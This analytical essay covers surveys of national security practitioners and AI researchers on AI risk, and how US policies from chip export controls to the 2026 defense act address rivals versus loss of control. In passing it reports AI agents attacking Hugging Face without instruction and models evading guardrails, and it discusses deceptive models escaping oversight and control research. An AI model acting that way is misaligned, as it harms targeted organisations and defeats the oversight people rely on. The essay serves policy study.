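The answers were ranges, so one of the nine might think the risk is 1 percent and the limit should be 4 percent. This means 25 people, or 45 percent of this group rather than 61 percent, clearly considered the risk too high. They were less than a quarter of everyone who took the survey.

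IST has sometimes made its findings sound stronger than they are. Its press release states that 33 percent of respondents "expected" a loss of control within ten years, but 33 percent was the median probability that respondents gave, not the share who expected it. Lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026). At least half of them put the probability at 33 percent or lower.

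### Who answered, and when

IST recruited respondents through its professional networks and referrals from earlier participants. About 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so their views may differ considerably from those of infantry officers or procurement officials who rarely think about AI. IST acknowledges that its sample probably overrepresents people interested in the risks it studies. It also showed everyone the answer options in the same order, which may have favored options near the top.

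The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, also campaigns on AI risk. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and some results, such as the low estimates of extinction risk, do little to help the campaign. The choice of questions may be a bigger problem, because IST reports how much risk of catastrophe respondents would accept for AI leadership but not how much risk of military defeat they would accept for safer AI.

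The survey opened soon after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, which may have made respondents more worried than they would have been in January. It closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili is sure that the summer's incidents would have influenced the results. Those incidents might well have raised the estimates for loss of control, but people also regained control in them. IST asked 42 respondents about regaining control of a rogue AI in cyberspace. None was highly confident that operators could do so, and 48 percent said it depended entirely on implementation.

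### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2023, Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 participants who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. For one version of the question, about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species," the median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which also surveyed the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event began, the audience's median answer to a similar question was around 50 percent. The wording and the date differed too, but much of the gap probably came from who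 chose to attend.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he told Scientific American that many of the survey's questions were written from the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk.

In the summer of 2024, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by asking 4,260 researchers to say in their own words what one thing about AI worried them most. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 percent, while 4.0 percent named alignment and control and 3.4 percent named existential risk. Fewer than ten mentioned geopolitical competition, the main worry in Hegseth's memo.

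O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3.4 percent as a correction to the AI safety field's focus on speculative dangers. It is a weaker correction than it looks, because the 2023 survey measured how likely researchers thought a disaster was, while the 2024 survey measured what they worried about most. Both results can be right, since a researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction may still worry most about jobs.

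*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on 2025 interviews with 25 leading researchers, many from the big AI labs. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more skeptical of explosive progress than the lab researchers were.

The comparable survey closest in time to IST's is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which polled AI experts between May 19 and June 10, 2026, while IST was still collecting answers. The institute also helped IST design its survey. But *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 percent of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is 80 times IST's threshold. It also asked experts to assume either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030.

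| Survey | Event | Median estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IST, 2026 | AI operates outside human control within ten years | 33% |
| IST, 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050 | Below 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2050 | 1% with slow progress, 5% with rapid progress |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |

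No two rows describe the same event, so the numbers can't be used to rank the groups by how worried they are. But anyone who sees a 5 percent chance of 800 million deaths must see at least a 5 percent chance of 10 million. The practitioners' median for 10 million was below 5 percent, so they do not appear more alarmed than AI experts who assume rapid progress, and may be less alarmed.

The two communities also have similar priorities, as both put hostile use first and disinformation near the top. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts each chose their three greatest concerns for the next five years from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by the centralization of power with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent. These percentages are much lower than the practitioners' 72 and 51, at least partly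 because such a long list spreads the votes.

### Why practitioners sound more cautious than the Pentagon's strategy

The survey report quotes Hegseth's claim that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, but does not indicate whether IST asked respondents if they agreed. The survey's question about speed and safety concerned AI development in general, while Hegseth's memo is about military adoption, so an officer could easily want AI labs to slow down and still want the Pentagon to adopt AI faster.

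Many respondents did want the government to move faster. When IST asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 percent named the speed of response, the most common answer. In roughly a quarter of the comments on what holds back military AI, respondents blamed slow procurement. One complained of "a culture that confuses caution with control," language similar to that of Hegseth's memo.

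On testing, however, the disagreement is real. Hegseth treats it as an obstacle, but about three-quarters of respondents rated it effective against catastrophic AI risks, more than for any other measure. (IST gives 74 percent in one place and 79 in another.)

The choice of respondents probably explains part of the remaining gap. Only about 45 of the 111 had ever worked at the Pentagon, and former diplomats probably favor arms control. But IST does not seem to have reached mainly people who were already alarmed, since respondents' estimates of catastrophe were far from those of the Harvard audience.

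Another possibility is that officials say in confidence what they can't say in public. In its press release, IST contrasts a strong consensus for mandatory regulation in the anonymous answers with the lack of broad public calls for it. The evidence for that consensus is thin. Of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions, 93 percent wanted some kind of standard, but only 26 percent chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. Former officials can also speak freely in public. Shanahan, for example, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, co-wrote the survey report's foreword. Comparing the answers of serving and former officials would test this explanation, but IST has published only combined results.

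Events may have mattered more. Several respondents said they had shortened their forecasts in recent months, and the January memo was already three months old when the survey opened. The White House also became more cautious, as its June memorandum and September accord with AI companies show. The memo may therefore have been a poor guide to official thinking by the summer, although the Pentagon has not withdrawn it.

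The respondents were giving opinions, whereas Hegseth was trying to speed up a department where, as one respondent put it, tolerance for failed programs "is almost zero." A leader in that position has good reason to overstate the case for speed. He may privately weigh the risks much as the respondents do, but his subordinates have to carry out the order as he wrote it.

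## Which framing moved which policy

A government has to decide which AI risks justify binding rules and who must follow them. Since 2022, the US government has imposed such rules for some risks and responded to others with research, committees and requests for help.

| Policy | Danger it addresses | Who has to act | Is it binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip export controls, from October 2022 | China's military gaining advanced AI | Chip exporters | Yes |
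| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Misuse for weapons and cyberattacks; models that evade human control | Developers of the largest models | They had to report, until January 2025 |
| AI Action Plan's call for research, July 2025 | Models too unpredictable for defense use | Federal research agencies | No |
| 2026 defense act, sections 1532 and 6604 | AI from rival states | The Pentagon and intelligence agencies | Yes |
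| 2026 defense act, sections 1533 and 6603 | Poorly tested models | The Pentagon and intelligence agencies | They must write standards |
| 2026 defense act, section 1535 | Future AI, including rivals' AGI | Senior Pentagon officials | They must meet and report |
| Executive order of June 2, 2026 | Models that find and exploit software flaws | Security agencies and AI developers | On agencies only |

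### Chip export controls

Security officials clearly drove the export controls of October 2022, when the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The department's main reason was that China was using such chips to modernize its military. A few weeks earlier, national security adviser Jake Sullivan had said that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies, and the NSCAI commissioners had recommended controls on chipmaking machines in 2021.

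Companies soon found ways around the controls. Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just under the limits, so the department tightened the limits in 2023. Chinese labs also used chips in other countries' data centers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

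Some safety advocates support the controls too. Anthropic has campaigned for stricter ones, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep large numbers of chips away from terrorists and reckless governments. When two groups want the same rule for different reasons, we can't tell from their support whose reasons mattered. The content of the rules is better evidence, and none limits how many chips an American company may buy. Someone mainly afraid of losing control of a superintelligence would want limits at home as well, as MIRI does.

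Wanting to beat China doesn't always lead to stricter rules. Washington still lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to China case by case, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Trump administration officials have argued that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

### Biden's two directives and their repeal

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to turning the safety researchers' main fear into a binding federal rule. It used the Defense Production Act to make developers tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests found. The order defined dangerous models to include those that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and those that could escape human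 oversight through deception.

The evidence of who pressed for the reporting rule is unusually good. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key part in drafting it, citing a recording of an internal meeting. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. But RAND has advised the Pentagon since the 1940s, so its involvement doesn't show that the idea came only from the safety field.

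President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Three days later, he told officials to end Biden's measures to regulate advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association.

Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, NSM-25, survived longer. It made the US AI Safety Institute the main contact for voluntary testing of new models, told intelligence agencies to help protect AI companies from foreign spies, and came with a list of forbidden military and intelligence uses. Trump replaced it with NSPM-11 in June 2026. In the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, officials complained that NSM-25 had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them dependent on single suppliers. They did not argue that its concerns about dangerous models were mistaken, and NSPM-11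 has its own testing requirements.

### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 described a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence" and called for removing regulations that slow companies down. It also recommended investing in three subjects that safety researchers had spent years promoting: robustness, interpretability (the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers), and control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned).

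The plan justified this research in terms the military would accept. Developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. Safety researchers would add that the model might be hiding something. The same experiments could serve both purposes, so the two groups can fund them without agreeing on the reason.

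Someone who worked on the plan had evidently read the safety field's research, but shared vocabulary is weaker evidence of influence than Politico's recording. The recommendation also did not commit anyone to funding it. In March 2026, CNAS was still urging the National Science Foundation and the defense and intelligence research agencies to look for ways to act on it.

### The 2026 defense act

The annual defense authorization act has become one of the few reliable ways for Congress to legislate on AI. The act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, bans the Pentagon from using AI systems from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. According to a summary by Legis1, the ban names the Chinese company DeepSeek and allows case-by-case waivers, for example for research. A separate section orders intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems.

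Congress was much less specific about American models. Section 1533 requires a Pentagon team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*, a July commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that Congress set no minimum level of performance. The framework isn't due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to finish assessing its major systems. Hegseth wants new models within 30 days of release, so the Pentagon could adopt several generations before the first required assessment.

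The requirement to assess "major" systems also covers only those with at least 500 users a year, so it could exclude a model that helped a staff of 200 plan a bombing campaign. Section 6603 similarly requires intelligence agencies to set standards and build facilities for testing models before they buy them.

Staffing may matter as much as the law. The Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, according to Government Accountability Office findings reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

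### The Pentagon committee on advanced AI

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, Congress told the Pentagon to prepare for AGI. The section creates a steering committee led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Two of the committee's six duties concern what adversaries might do with advanced AI. Others include forecasting the technology, writing a policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence," and assessing whether people will be able to override them. The text does not mention alignment, although overriding a system that resists would require solving part of that problem.

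The committee has produced nothing public so far. Congress told the Pentagon to establish it by April 1, 2026, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that it existed, and none seems to have appeared since. It may be working privately, because the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce its creation or meetings. It must report to Congress by January 31, 2027 and publish the unclassified part. It has no staff or budget of its own, has to meet only once every three months, and expires at the end of 2027.

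Groups with quite different politics wanted the committee. Americans for Responsible Innovation claims it helped shape both the House and Senate versions and helped section 1533 survive the final negotiations (ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*). Advocacy groups have good reason to exaggerate their influence, but this claim is at least specific. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, listed the committee among its priorities in the act (AFPI).

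RAND's influence is plausible but harder to establish. In March 2025, Mitre described his five AGI problems to a U.S. Senate subcommittee chaired by Mike Rounds. That July, Rounds introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with the same deadline and many of the same members. Mitre's testimony may have prompted the bill, or Rounds may have called the hearing because he was already interested in the subject.

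Congress later took AGI out of the committee's name but kept it in the text without defining it, as Lawfare notes. Members can therefore emphasize different parts of the committee's work. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth about the committee's importance to competition with China. According to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026), Banks wanted the committee to examine China's security practices, identify its most influential AI figures and consider what sabotage of frontier models might look like. He also co-sponsored the bill that would make Pentagon contractors report misbehaving models, so he has addressed misalignment as well as competition with China.

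### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The June order responded to the danger of a model that can break into computers. Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview for that reason two months earlier. The Arms Control Association counts the model, along with evidence of models evading their guardrails, among the causes of the administration's change of direction.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) treats AI risk mostly as a problem of hostile people and weak defenses. It gives security agencies 30 days to act on their own networks, creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws, and directs prosecutors to prioritize people who use AI to hack. Six weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The order's provision on people who use AI to commit crimes doesn't clearly cover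 that case.

The order also rules out reading its voluntary early-access arrangement as authority for mandatory licensing or approval.

Trump cited competition with China when he canceled the May 21 signing of an earlier version of the order. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead," Newsday reported. The final version cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30, which Politico called a victory for the AI industry, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Industry lobbying and Trump's concern about China could both explain the shorter review, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

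The same preference for cooperation shaped the accord of September 29, when the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

### The unfinished 2027 defense bill

According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own. Congress had not passed a final bill by December 5.

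The Senate committee's version would restrict the Pentagon more than current law does. Arms Control Today reports that this version would write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law and require such systems to let operators intervene, end an attack or take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of how a system selected its targets, and no AI could decide to launch a nuclear weapon. A new repository would collect system failures, near misses and "unintended behavior," which would make it a good place for safety researchers to record early signs of misalignment.

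But the provisions rest mainly on the military's idea that humans are responsible for the use of force, and the same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Most of the provisions' language follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work against adversaries who adapt, although the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

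The looser House version would give the Pentagon a year after enactment to update its policy on autonomous weapons, and would require procedures to identify which commander authorized, supervised and ended each use of force.

Chip controls made faster progress. Faisal reports that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills. One of them, which Banks championed, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell chips are a generation ahead of the H200.

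### Shared staff and funders

Some of the people behind these policies belonged to both communities. Jason Matheny ran the intelligence agencies' research arm, then founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. He later worked in the Biden White House and now runs RAND. Until the end of 2023, he also sat on a trust that helps govern Anthropic, VentureBeat reported.

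Two of his CSET colleagues followed similar paths. Tarun Chhabra worked on the chip controls at the National Security Council and later joined Anthropic. Ben Buchanan became Biden's AI adviser and worked on the 2023 order and the 2024 memorandum. It is often hard to say which community moved a Biden-era policy, because the same small group of people had learned from both.

Critics think this network brought one group's fears into policymaking. An anonymous biosecurity researcher told Politico that funders linked to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much AI safety funding, had carried out "an epic infiltration" of Washington. Critics usually complain that the funders' focus on catastrophe draws attention away from present harms such as bias. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told VentureBeat that he did not consider language models an existential threat.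 Cohere competes with Anthropic, so he also had a commercial interest.

Marek Posard, a RAND sociologist, replied that RAND values diverse views and is "not set up" for anyone to push an ideology. Posard considered effective altruism unhelpful to AI policy, so at least one dissenter felt free to speak. Mark Beall, who had led AI policy at the Pentagon, rejected the idea that outsiders had fooled officials, because the Pentagon had worked on AI safety long before effective altruists arrived.

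CNAS states that it keeps sole editorial control of its work and publishes its donors' names each year. This answers the charge that donors write its conclusions, but donors can still decide which questions get a paper. *Off Target*, which Coefficient Giving funded, recommends that the government fund alignment research and hire people who understand it. Readers should know about this connection, but they can check most of the paper's evidence in published experiments.

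*Off Target* came out three months after the 2026 defense act became law, so it can't have inspired sections 1533 and 1535, but its advice may affect how officials carry them out.

The critics' account fits 2023 better than the years since. The one federal rule that required developers to report on dangerous models is gone. The funders can still claim a less obvious success, since Congress has written AGI into law and the White House has endorsed research on AI control.

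### Why rivals get binding rules

Since January 2025, most of the binding federal rules, such as the chip controls and the DeepSeek ban, have come from fear of rivals. Concern about what American models might do has led mostly to research plans, testing standards, a committee and voluntary agreements.

Part of the explanation is probably that officials can only enforce what they can measure. A customs officer can identify a chip, but nobody can yet certify that a model is aligned, so it makes sense to fund research first. That doesn't explain the June order, which gives the NSA a test and a threshold for dangerous hacking ability but doesn't require developers above the threshold to submit their models. Biden's order also showed that a government can make companies report their test results without first agreeing on what alignment is.

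A policy's success also seems to depend on whom it burdens. American developers can lobby the president and argue that a burden on them helps China, while a Chinese laboratory has little influence in Washington. Nvidia, an American company that loses sales under the chip controls, has won exceptions to them.

Some domestic rules are binding. Directive 3000.09 restricts the Pentagon's own weapons, and under the 2026 act the Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days of waiving the directive's review. Another section of the act requires security standards to protect AI contractors' systems from theft and tampering, but it also directs the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

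The clearest exceptions are the laws California and New York have passed requiring developers of frontier models to publish safety information. Congress considered overriding state AI laws in the 2026 defense act but dropped the idea shortly before passage. Basumallik and colleagues expected that Congress might try again in the 2027 bill.
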